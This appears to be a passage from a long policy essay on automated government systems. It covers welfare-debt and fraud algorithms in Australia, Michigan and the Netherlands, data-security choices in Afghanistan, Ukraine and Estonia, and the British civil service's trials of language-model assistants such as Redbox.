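| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
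| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due if averaging were right | None | A$425 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$175 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed debt comes to A$2,275, although she reported her income truthfully and received the right amount. The average also understates her earnings while she was working, but this does not help her because she was not claiming then. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be five years old, even though the department had the power to demand the missing evidence from employers.

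The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in August 2022, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor consistent with the income rules. Its report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Albanese, quoted those words on the day the report appeared, in a statement titled *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

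### Legal advice that changed nothing

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, learned of the plan in October 2014 and asked for legal advice. In November, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, the journal of the New South Wales law society, reports that the commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. The scheme went into the 2015 budget as a way to save money.

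Several bodies could have stopped the robodebt scheme later. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, reported on the scheme in 2017 without addressing whether it was legal. The royal commission found that this gave it "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Tribunals rejected averaging in many appeals, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A tribunal could cancel the appellant's debt, but its decision did not bind the department in other cases.

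In September 2017 lawyers at the Department of Social Services asked for new advice to justify averaging, while others were questioning whether it was lawful. The commission criticised this request (Neilson, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, 2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in her preface that officials had gone to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings" (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis.

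In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. A year later it settled a class action by agreeing to pay A$112 million, in addition to refunding or cancelling the debts. Claimants challenged that settlement as too low after the commission's hearings revealed what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

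### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find discrepancies in unemployment claims, decide whether claimants had committed fraud and assess penalties. Bridge Michigan, a news site, describes it as designed to operate without human oversight. The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

A Michigan state review in 2016 found that 93 per cent of the unemployment fraud determinations it examined were wrong (Michigan Public, 2016). It covered more than 20,000 cases in which a computer had made the determination (Associated Press, 2017). The figure therefore does not apply to all unemployment claims, or to the roughly 28,000 other cases that the computer flagged but in which staff played some part.

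The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives partial results for the cases that involved staff. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. Staff involvement may have prevented many errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed from the start. Since the agency still withdrew almost half of the accusations it reviewed, staff involvement was evidently not a proper check.

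In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, much the same mistake as Robodebt's. Suppose a man earns US$1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then loses his job. His employer reports US$6,500 for the quarter, an average of US$500 a week. He claims benefit for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging makes it look as if he earned US$500 in each of those weeks and concealed it. Even if he had failed to report some earnings, wage records could not show whether he did so deliberately.

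MiDAS flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, according to Bridge Michigan. The state paid US$20 million in 2022 to settle a class action, and later chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for US$78 million. According to a later audit, the agency had made the opposite mistake during the pandemic by removing fraud controls from the system.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit model

In the Dutch scandal, the benefits office used a risk model to select new or changed rent and childcare benefit claims for staff to examine, according to Eerste Kamer (2024), a study published by the upper house of parliament. This was what section 1 calls partial automation, since a member of staff still handled each selected claim.

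One of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Another was how long the applicant had held a citizen service number, which is usually shorter for recent immigrants. The government described both indicators in a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit, and the data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had found the use of nationality in that benefit unlawful.

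The way a model selects claims for review matters even if staff then judge every claim fairly. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 Dutch parents and 2,000 foreign parents each make one claim, and 5 per cent of the claims in each group contain an error. The model sends staff 5 per cent of the Dutch parents' claims and 20 per cent of the foreign parents' claims. If it is no better than chance at finding errors within each group, staff will find five errors among the Dutch parents and twenty among the foreign parents. Foreign parents are then four times as likely to have to repay money, although they made no more mistakes. The results may also convince officials that nationality predicts errors.

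An error could be ruinous because, under a separate rule, the tax authority for years demanded the whole benefit back if parents had failed to pay or document even a small part of their childcare costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

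Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection regulator, said that the tax authority had misled his investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The office stopped using the model in November 2019, at first only because it needed the staff for a backlog of objections and complaints. The state secretary for finance told the Tweede Kamer that the office abandoned the model permanently in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection law. The office had not adequately described the privacy risks, and adopted the required assessment only in March 2021. In December 2024 the government was still considering whether and how to compensate people for the model's effects.

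### The SyRI judgment

The Netherlands had another controversial system in the same years, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which people often confuse with the childcare-benefit model. Officials at the social affairs ministry devised it in 2014. It combined records from different public bodies to list people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020).

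Civil society groups challenged SyRI in court. Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning of threats to the rights of "the poorest in society" (quoted by the American Society of International Law). On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

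The Hague District Court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but it required a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The government had not disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators, so the judges could not verify how the system reached its results or whether it discriminated, and people it flagged could not effectively dispute the reasons. The court also held that a risk report significantly affected someone's private life even though it had no legal consequences of its own. This counters the common defence that a flag is harmless because an official still has to investigate.

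The court did not establish that SyRI's results were wrong, because the government's secrecy prevented anyone outside it from testing them. The court counted this against the government. In the Horizon trials, a similar inability to test the software's results had worked against the defendants.

### How much of the harm came from software

Defenders of automation can argue that the computers mostly carried out decisions that ministers, managers and courts had made. One way to test this argument is to imagine clerks applying the same rules by hand.

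The argument holds best for Robodebt's method, which would have produced the same false debts if clerks had applied it with calculators. Better software would have produced them faster. But a clerk needs time for each file and might have started to doubt the method after several angry phone calls. Automation let the department send demands faster than anyone could check them.

The same argument applies to the size of the Dutch repayments. The courts then read the law as requiring full repayment, so a parent chosen by lottery would have faced the same demand. This does not excuse how the office selected parents. Using nationality was also a policy choice, but the model applied it to every claim without applicants being able to see that it did.

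Michigan's averaging was a bad rule of the same type as Australia's. The agency also chose to let a program find people guilty of fraud, and a different program would not have made that acceptable.

The argument is much weaker for Horizon. No policy required the system to report false shortfalls. Even so, a software fault alone would have led only to disputes about the accounts. Those disputes became convictions only because the Post Office demanded repayment, had the power to prosecute and failed to disclose known faults. A fairer rule of evidence would have helped the defendants, and so would honest disclosure under the existing rule.

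People pointed out many of these faults while there was still time to limit the harm, but the officials who heard them had reasons not to look further. An Australian official who reported that averaging was illegal would also have been reporting that the budget savings were not real. If the Post Office had admitted a fault in one case, it would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction. In Michigan, penalties for fraud went into a state fund, which Congressman Sander Levin wanted auditors to examine. The automation bias that researchers have studied in laboratories might explain why a caseworker accepts one bad figure, but not why the Department of Social Services, which received written advice against averaging in 2014, was looking for a way to justify it three years later.

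## Systems cancelled, captured or evacuated, 2003–2022

The welfare and accounting systems described above ran for years despite their errors because the institutions behind them had reasons to keep them. Political events can also end a system regardless of how well it works, as the coup in Chile ended Cybersyn. In 2003 the US Defense Department cancelled a market for forecasting political events one day after two senators denounced it. In 2021 the Taliban took over Afghan ministries whose databases identified the soldiers who had fought them. In 2022 Ukraine moved state records onto foreign companies' computers during the Russian invasion. The Afghan and Ukrainian systems stored records and gave no advice, but any adviser that relies on such records can be lost with them.

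### A market in political forecasts

The Policy Analysis Market was a project of DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, traces it to 2000, when an official at the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA to pay for research on prediction markets.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the king of Jordan loses his throne this year, and sells for 7 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 10 per cent expects to make 3 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 4 per cent sells. Officials can read the price as a rough estimate of the probability, based on what all the traders know.

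According to the Los Angeles Times (2003), the Pentagon hoped to learn what traders thought about the impact of American involvement in Iraq and the stability of the Jordanian monarchy. Combined contracts can link two such questions. Suppose three contracts each pay $1: one if American troops leave Iraq this year, one if the Jordanian king falls, and one if both happen. If these sell for 20, 7 and 3 cents, traders put the chance of the king's fall at 3/20, or 15 per cent, if the troops leave, and at (7 − 3)/(100 − 20), or 5 per cent, if they stay.

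An adviser could not tell from these prices whether withdrawal would endanger the king, because they would look the same if a wider war were likely to cause both events. Traders in such markets can also lose money by giving a useful warning. If they bid the price of a contract on an attack up to 60 cents and the police then prevent the attack, the contract pays nothing.

### Cancelled in a day

Traders were due to start registering for DARPA's Policy Analysis Market on 1 August 2003 and trading on 1 October. DARPA had spent more than $500,000 on the project, and the Pentagon had asked for another $8 million over two years. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference and showed reporters pages from the project's website. Wyden and Dorgan (2003) called the scheme offensive and nearly useless, and used the phrase "terrorism betting parlors" in their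 letter to the Pentagon.

Newspapers took up the attack the next morning (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). Later that day John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate's armed services committee, announced that the Pentagon had agreed to stop the project (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). The market had produced no forecasts, so nobody could defend it by pointing to its results.

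The senators objected, among other things, that terrorists could profit by betting on their own attacks. Charles Polk, whose company was developing the market, answered that such a bet would be the kind of warning the market was meant to pick up. But MSNBC (2003) also reported that DARPA had promised traders it would be unable to identify them. Officials would have seen the price rise but not known who was buying, which makes Polk's answer much less convincing.

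Hanson blamed the website's "unfortunate examples", which included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003). Better examples might have helped, but DARPA was already in trouble with Congress. According to Looney, Congress had moved earlier that year to scale back the agency's Terrorism Information Awareness programme, which proposed to scan commercial databases on millions of Americans. The same DARPA office ran both projects, and its head, John Poindexter, left the agency soon afterwards.

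### The intelligence agencies' own market

American intelligence agencies later ran their own prediction market on a classified network that only government analysts could use. Traders used points instead of money. The market therefore had neither the cash winnings nor the anonymous outsiders that had caused most offence in 2003. Thousands of people joined, and several hundred took part regularly.

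Researchers compared this market with the agencies' written reports and found the market significantly more accurate. Such comparisons often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25.

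Intelligence reports usually use words like "likely" or "possible" and give no number, so the researchers asked five analysts who had not written the reports to estimate the probability each one implied. A critic who reanalysed the data found that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. The market may therefore have beaten only a poor translation of the reports into numbers, and a few good forecasters working alone might have done as well.

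The market closed in 2020. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe a decade in which the agencies funded the market and a method of combining forecasts collected through polls, but struggled to incorporate either into their regular reports. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed people about these efforts. The challenges it lists include where a forecasting platform sits in the bureaucracy, how easy it is to use, and who writes the questions.

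The market closed despite a good, though disputed, accuracy record. Analysts could write their reports without it, so its closure probably interrupted nobody's work. In the Netherlands, by contrast, rival parties use the planning bureau's costings in every election campaign and would notice if the bureau stopped producing them. The 2003 market ended far more publicly than its successor, but it had the same weakness, which was that nobody with power outside DARPA needed it.

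### What the Taliban took over

The databases in Afghanistan were dangerous because they worked well enough for an enemy to use, whereas a tool that nobody needs can disappear without much harm.

The United States paid for the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which the interior and defence ministries used to pay the police and the army. It was meant to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist, so it had to tie each payment to a real person. Techdirt (2021) quotes an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, which found that a recruit's entry could name his relatives and the tribal elders who had vouched for him. These details made fraud harder, but they would also help anyone looking for a soldier in hiding.

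Estimates of the system's size differ. A former senior security official said it covered more than 700,000 people, with records going back forty years, according to Daily Sabah. FindBiometrics puts it at about half a million records. In early 2021 the ministries added a biometric system to it that used physical features such as fingerprints to identify criminals and members of the security forces. The journalist Annie Jacobsen, cited in il manifesto's *An American panopticon is now in the hands of the Taliban*, reported that this second system was meant to cover 80 per cent of Afghans.

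Foreign donors also helped build Afghanistan's digital identity card, which includes fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. The German company Dermalog supplied equipment that recorded voters' fingerprints and faces at polling stations. The company confirmed 1.9 million biometrically registered votes in the 2019 presidential election, according to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*.

The first alarming reports were about handheld scanners that recorded fingerprints and irises and sent them to a Pentagon database. American officials told The Intercept that the Taliban had captured the devices during their advance in August 2021 (*The Taliban Have Seized U.S. Military Biometrics Devices*). FindBiometrics reports that the scanners could access only limited information, such as local watchlists. The main American database was on secure servers elsewhere.

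The Afghan government kept its databases in Kabul because it owned them. In principle, a country should want this, since a ministry that holds its own data does not depend on a foreign power. But whoever took the ministry's building also took the data. The Pentagon lost some scanners, while Afghans who had worked for their own state risked losing control of their whole service history.

### Possession and use

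The evidence that the Taliban took over equipment and government systems is much stronger than the evidence that they used the payroll records to find people. Techdirt wrote in August 2021 that the government databases were "almost certainly" in the Taliban's hands. PBS's *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban* more cautiously called the fate of the payroll system uncertain. In March 2022, Human Rights Watch still thought the Taliban might not have access to the payroll system, according to Inverse's *Taliban utilizes leftover biometric data to monitor Afghans*, though the Taliban had other systems with sensitive data.

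The Taliban's intentions were clearer. They said they would use such information against people they considered enemies, according to an article collected by the Social Science Research Council. It is hard to prove that they did, because an investigator would have to link an arrest to a search of a particular database, and the Taliban could also find former soldiers through informants, neighbours and paper files.

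The uncertainty was itself harmful. A former policeman who could not change his fingerprints and did not know whether the Taliban had his record had to behave as if they did.

### The law that let Ukraine's data leave

Russian forces created a similar danger in Ukraine when they occupied Kherson in 2022. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn that works with NATO, describes how they seized local data centres and network equipment. By then the central government was moving much of its data abroad.

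The usual account is that, a week before the invasion, parliament allowed Ukraine to transfer its registers abroad. Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* gives this account, and dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* quotes the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that a law passed in February 2022 had allowed the transfer.

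The law does not support him. The Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, passed *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services") on 17 February 2022, and Article 11 prohibits agencies from processing state registers in data centres abroad. The law did remove a broader ban on processing personal data in foreign clouds, which parliament had adopted in late 2021. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2021) thought the broader ban was probably a drafting accident. Removing it had no immediate effect, because the law came into force only on 16 September, as the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine confirms.

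On 12 March, after the invasion began, Ukraine's cabinet allowed state and local authorities to put their systems in foreign clouds, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Parliament passed a law to the same effect three days later. It covered the period of martial law and the six months afterwards, and allowed agencies to keep encrypted copies in Ukrainian embassies as well as in foreign data centres. Parliament did not publish the law until 30 June, and it took effect the next day.

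On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Amazon's Liam Maxwell met the Ukrainian ambassador for lunch in London, and they listed the most essential data with pen and paper, starting with the population register, land ownership and tax payments (Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022)). Three days later Amazon's staff began copying data onto rugged portable storage devices, according to Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud*. If state registers were among the first data to leave, they left almost two weeks before the cabinet allowed it.

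The officials were probably right to act, since a missile could have destroyed irreplaceable records, including the country's land register, while they waited for permission. But they were relying on everyone else to overlook the law, and an official who had insisted on waiting would have been legally correct.

### Dependence on the rescuers

Amazon says it moved more than 10 petabytes of data. The Atlantic Council (2026) notes that this total includes data from universities and private companies, so it does not show how much belonged to the state. In June 2022 a Ukrainian deputy minister said that about 150 state registers, or copies of them, had gone abroad or were being considered for transfer (GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country*). Fedorov later said that more than 100 registers and other systems were in the cloud.

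In December 2022 Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers set conditions for these transfers. The security service had to approve each foreign supplier. State secrets had to stay in Ukraine, and confidential data abroad had to be encrypted with keys that only the responsible agency and its administrators could use.

Encryption protects a backup copy well, because the supplier can store it without reading it. It protects a system that runs in the cloud less well, because the supplier's computers normally have to decrypt a record to search or change it. It also doesn't stop the supplier from ending the service, as foreign governments learned when they lost access to some AI models in June 2026. Ukraine therefore kept most of its control over who could read the data, but it let foreign companies run the systems, and those companies could also shut them down.

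The companies supported Ukraine and at first charged many users nothing. Three years later some of the free periods had ended, according to dev.ua, but the managers in charge of these systems did not want to move back. An author writing for the IT Ukraine Association estimates that Ukrainian spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms rose from 1.3 billion hryvnias in 2021 to more than 7 billion in 2025. By the same estimate, Amazon and Microsoft account for over 80 per cent of foreign suppliers' sales.

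The emergency rules required agencies to return the data to Ukraine within six months of the end of martial law. In February 2025 the government adopted new rules that, according to dev.ua, allow data to stay abroad after the war. This may well be sensible while Russia can still strike Ukrainian data centres, but it makes an emergency measure permanent. In its draft plan for 2026–2031, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation acknowledges that dependence on a single supplier raises costs and makes them harder to predict. It proposes spreading state systems among several suppliers, creating a national cloud in protected data centres, and setting up "data embassies" abroad.

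### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia already had a data embassy. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 and keeps copies of important state databases in a data centre there. Luxembourg's authorities need permission to enter the Estonian part, much as they would to enter a foreign embassy. The two countries needed a treaty because a server room is not a diplomatic mission, so ordinary diplomatic law might not have protected it.

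The Ukrainian draft also describes a simpler version, with servers inside an existing embassy. It states that embassy premises are Ukrainian sovereign territory, which is a common mistake. The building remains part of the host country, although the host's officials may not enter it without consent. The host can still break off relations and require the diplomats to leave.

Estonia's arrangement has two advantages over Ukraine's rescue. Estonia negotiated it in peacetime, when it could take its time and refuse bad terms. Its partner is also a government bound by a treaty, whereas a company may change its prices or obey an order from its own government. The agreement makes a sudden cut-off less likely, but one is still possible because Estonia depends on a single host for the building, power and connection.

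A treaty also does not protect the data from someone who logs in with a valid password. If an invader in Tallinn forced an official to hand over her credentials, the servers in Luxembourg would still accept them. Estonia would need someone abroad with the means and clear authority to cancel them.

### The power to destroy

A government can also keep data from an enemy by destroying it. The Afghan government could have erased the payroll database only while it controlled the ministry, when its soldiers were still fighting. Erasing it would have stopped their pay and shown them that their leaders expected to lose. Officials who have to make such a decision during a crisis will probably wait too long.

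Officials also need the technical means to destroy the data. Overwriting a large database takes time, and somebody has to know where every copy is. If the ministry has encrypted all the copies, it can make them unreadable in seconds by destroying the key. But this works only if nobody has kept a spare key or an unencrypted copy, and officials cannot check this while an army is approaching.

An outgoing government could misuse the same power to erase evidence of fraud and call this a security measure, or to leave an elected successor without the records it needs to govern. Poindexter himself deleted thousands of messages from the White House email system in 1986, when he was Reagan's national security adviser and the Iran–Contra affair was becoming public. Investigators recovered them from backup tapes. In January 1989 the outgoing administration planned to erase such tapes, but a court stopped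 it on Reagan's last full day in office.

One safeguard is to require several people to agree before anyone can destroy the key. The table shows the trade-off with invented numbers. In it, each of five people has a 70 per cent chance of being reachable and willing to act in a real emergency, and a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper deletion.

| People who must agree | Chance that deletion succeeds in an emergency | Chance of improper deletion |
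|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Any three of five | 84% | 0.9% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five gives up some reliability in an emergency but removes nearly all of the risk of misuse. But this calculation assumes that the five decide independently. If they all owe their jobs to the same president, or are in the same building when soldiers arrive, the real figures are much worse. Some should therefore be judges or opposition members, and some should be abroad.

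A sealed copy in another country further protects against misuse, because an official can't destroy the evidence by erasing the data at home. But somebody must decide who may open it. The key should go to an elected successor and not to an invading army, but after a coup or a disputed election both sides will claim to be the government. Unless the law or the treaty names a body to decide between them, the host country or the company that owns the servers will have to choose.

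## Language-model assistants in government, 2023–2026

Ukraine moved its records onto foreign companies' computers because of an invasion. Officials elsewhere routinely send documents to such companies when they ask a language model to summarise a report or draft a reply. A government can redesign or shut down the software around the model, but it has much less control over the model itself.

### One request, step by step

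Britain's Redbox, an AI chatbot for civil servants, is unusually well documented. The prime minister's office created the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) to build AI tools for government. i.AI developed Redbox and named it after the red cases in which ministers carry their papers. The aim was to give it to every civil servant, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. i.AI published the code, which the Department for Business and Trade used to build its own version. The department's *DBT: Redbox* (2025) explains how this version worked in early 2025, when about 200 people were trying it.

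Suppose one of them has to brief a minister on trade talks. She uploads six documents and asks, "What have we offered on ceramics?"

When an official uploads a document, Redbox cuts it into short passages. Amazon's Titan embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The official chooses the documents and the department's engineers decide how to cut them up, but only Amazon can alter the embedding model.

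The software classifies each question as a search, a summary or a chat, and handles each type differently. It also adds instructions that the user does not see, such as to answer only from the passages supplied. The engineers write these instructions and can change them in minutes. If they added "keep any discussion of risks brief", every briefing in the department might become a little more optimistic, and users would have no obvious way to find out why. i.AI deliberately kept its instructions short. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT - Redbox* (2025) calls its version the "thinnest possible wrapper" around the models, because detailed instructions had helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers in others.

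Next comes the search. The embedding model turns the question into numbers too, and the software compares them with those of each passage using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If the question is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a passage about the ceramics offer is (0.6, 0.8, 0), both have length 1, so the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96. A passage about the delegation's hotel, at (0.6, 0, 0.8), has a similarity of 0.48.

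The trade department's engineers set the threshold at 0.65, which they considered high, so that only relevant passages would pass. This excludes the passage about the hotel. But a passage that refers to "tableware" might score 0.62 and also be excluded, even if it contains the latest offer. The answer would then be out of date, and the official would see no warning in it.

Redbox sends the question, the instructions and the selected passages to the language model. The trade department used Claude 3 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic decides how to train its models, Amazon decides which ones to offer, and the department chooses from Amazon's list.

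The answer includes citations to the documents. According to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*, NHS England staff worked on an early version of the tool, mainly to make sure that answers included references and that these came through correctly. The official can use a citation to check a sentence against its source, but not to discover the passage about tableware, because the model never received it. The department told users that they were responsible for checking.

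The trade department kept a copy of every exchange in its own data store. Members of the product team, evaluators and some senior managers could ask for access with a valid reason. The department acknowledged that an official's questions, taken together, might identify her, which could make people wary of asking anything awkward. By contrast, i.AI stored data from the central version for only 30 days, and even administrators could not access it. An inquiry into a ministerial decision taken three months earlier would therefore find no record in i.AI's store of what the assistant had told anyone.

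The trade department held the data, ran the software and could inspect the log. It could change everything except the two models, on which every answer depended.

### When the model changes

The department published its account of Redbox in October 2025, with usage figures from February. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3 Sonnet from its own service. A cloud company may offer a model for longer than its developer does, but the customer eventually has to switch models, even if the old one was good enough.

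Moving to a new model takes more than changing a name in the settings, because a model that scores better overall can still do worse on some questions. Suppose the department's engineers have 200 test questions. The old model answers 180 correctly and the new one answers 188, getting 18 right that the old model got wrong and 10 wrong that the old model got right. An official whose work depends on one of those 10 now gets worse advice from a tool that looks exactly the same. To find such cases, the department must keep the old model's answers and compare them with the new ones one by one.

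When engineers change the embedding model, they have to process every stored document again, because numbers from different models are not comparable. They also need a new threshold, since 0.65 may be strict with one model and lax with another.

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds Britain's online public services, ran two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*, a summary of press coverage, reports that accuracy rose from 76 to 90 per cent. The improvement came partly from newer models and partly from GDS's own work. One wrong answer in ten is still a lot for questions about visas or benefit claims. The more powerful models also took longer to answer, 10.7 seconds on average, which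 users found too slow. GDS was nevertheless confident enough to start opening the chatbot to more people, as its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains.

### Time saved and work done

British ministers have justified these assistants mainly by the time they save. In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that would be about 95 hours, or nearly 13 days of 7.5 hours each.

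Users estimated these savings themselves, and nobody timed them. People who like a new tool may overestimate its benefits and be more willing to answer a survey about it. Users also may not know what happens to their work afterwards. If an official saves 30 minutes on a briefing but her manager spends an extra 20 minutes correcting it, she will truthfully report saving 30 minutes, although the department has saved only 10.

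The trade department ran its own Copilot trial at about the same time, and also watched people carry out set tasks. Those with Copilot wrote emails and summarised reports faster and somewhat better than those without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed a spreadsheet more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators found no good evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, but they had collected little data on that question, so Copilot may still have raised output. The effect differed so much from one task to another that "26 minutes a day" can't be used as a measure of output.

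The Department for Business and Trade planned to survey people before and after they received access to Redbox and to have them keep a diary for a week, according to its *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025). Both methods are good for finding out what people use a tool for, but neither can establish what the same people would have produced without it. To estimate that, a department could give the assistant to a random half of a team for three months and count how many briefings from each half the minister's office accepted without corrections.

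The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, calculated that civil servants spend about 30 minutes a day on email and that AI could cut this by more than 70 per cent, or at least 21 minutes. This is similar to the saving that users reported in the Copilot trial, but it does not confirm their reports because it is only an estimate of what might be possible.

### Redbox and the department that owned it

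i.AI moved into GDS in January 2025, as the government's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* records, and GDS was by then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Redbox seemed to be doing well. In February 2025 it had about 2,000 users in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office, and was adding about 150 a week.

Ten months later i.AI retired Redbox. According to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, the government's reason was that Microsoft packages it had already bought included similar tools. Redbox's developers moved to GOV.UK Chat and to other tools in Humphrey, a set of AI programs named after the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes, Minister*.

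The digital government minister, Ian Murray, wrote to a parliamentary committee that DSIT was closing several more pilots to concentrate on replacing outdated systems and on tools with a greater effect on the public. He said that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of the pilots. The table is based on the account of his letter in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

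| Tool | Purpose | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | Summarising policy and preparing briefings | Closed |
| Parlex | Searching decades of parliamentary debate | Closed |
| Caddy | Helping advisers at the charity Citizens Advice | Closed |
| Medguard | Supporting pharmacists | Closed |
| Extract | Digitising old planning documents | In development |
| Consult | Analysing responses to public consultations | In development |

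DSIT itself lasted only until July. On the 22nd the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that other departments would take over its work. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved GDS to the culture department and responsibility for AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office. This left i.AI in an odd position, because it belonged to GDS but its job was to get the public sector to use AI. The announcement did not mention the team. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) put a new AI Taskforce in charge of AI adoption, with a chair who reports directly to the prime minister. It did not mention i.AI either.

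On 6 August the MP Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee, pointed out that the press had reported where DSIT's teams would go but ministers had not confirmed it (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Four days later the AI Taskforce had a director general, Ollie Ilott (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

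i.AI had not been a neglected corner of the department. In June DSIT had called it "the government's in-house AI team" in *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026), and in early July its *About us* page gave its size as about 60 engineers and other staff. The team probably survived the summer. By 2 September the *Site Map* of its website listed an article about AI adoption that had not been there two months earlier. But a new article does not establish whether i.AI answered to the culture department or to the taskforce. Someone running a council's planning office and hoping to use Extract would have wanted to know. Consult had a waiting list, and i.AI planned to offer it across government in 2027, according to AI Engineer's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI)*, but that plan dates from when the team was still part of DSIT.

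Reorganisation can also harm a technical team without closing it. This was GDS's third move in three years, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), citing *The Register*. Laura Gilbert, who used to direct data science in the prime minister's office, said that staff who get no explanation start looking for other jobs, and the best find them very quickly. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a similar warning from Ian Hogarth, who chairs the government's AI Security Institute. These were predictions from experienced people, and neither said how many staff had left.

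i.AI retired Redbox seven months before Burnham abolished DSIT, because the government was already paying for a substitute. Redbox, unlike Cybersyn, therefore did not end because it lost its political patron. Support for AI at the top of government also outlasted the department. In December 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the first winners of a scheme to back British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The abolition did leave i.AI's remaining tools without a clear owner. This is a milder problem than losing political support, but it could still end the tools if engineers leave or the taskforce prefers to buy alternatives.

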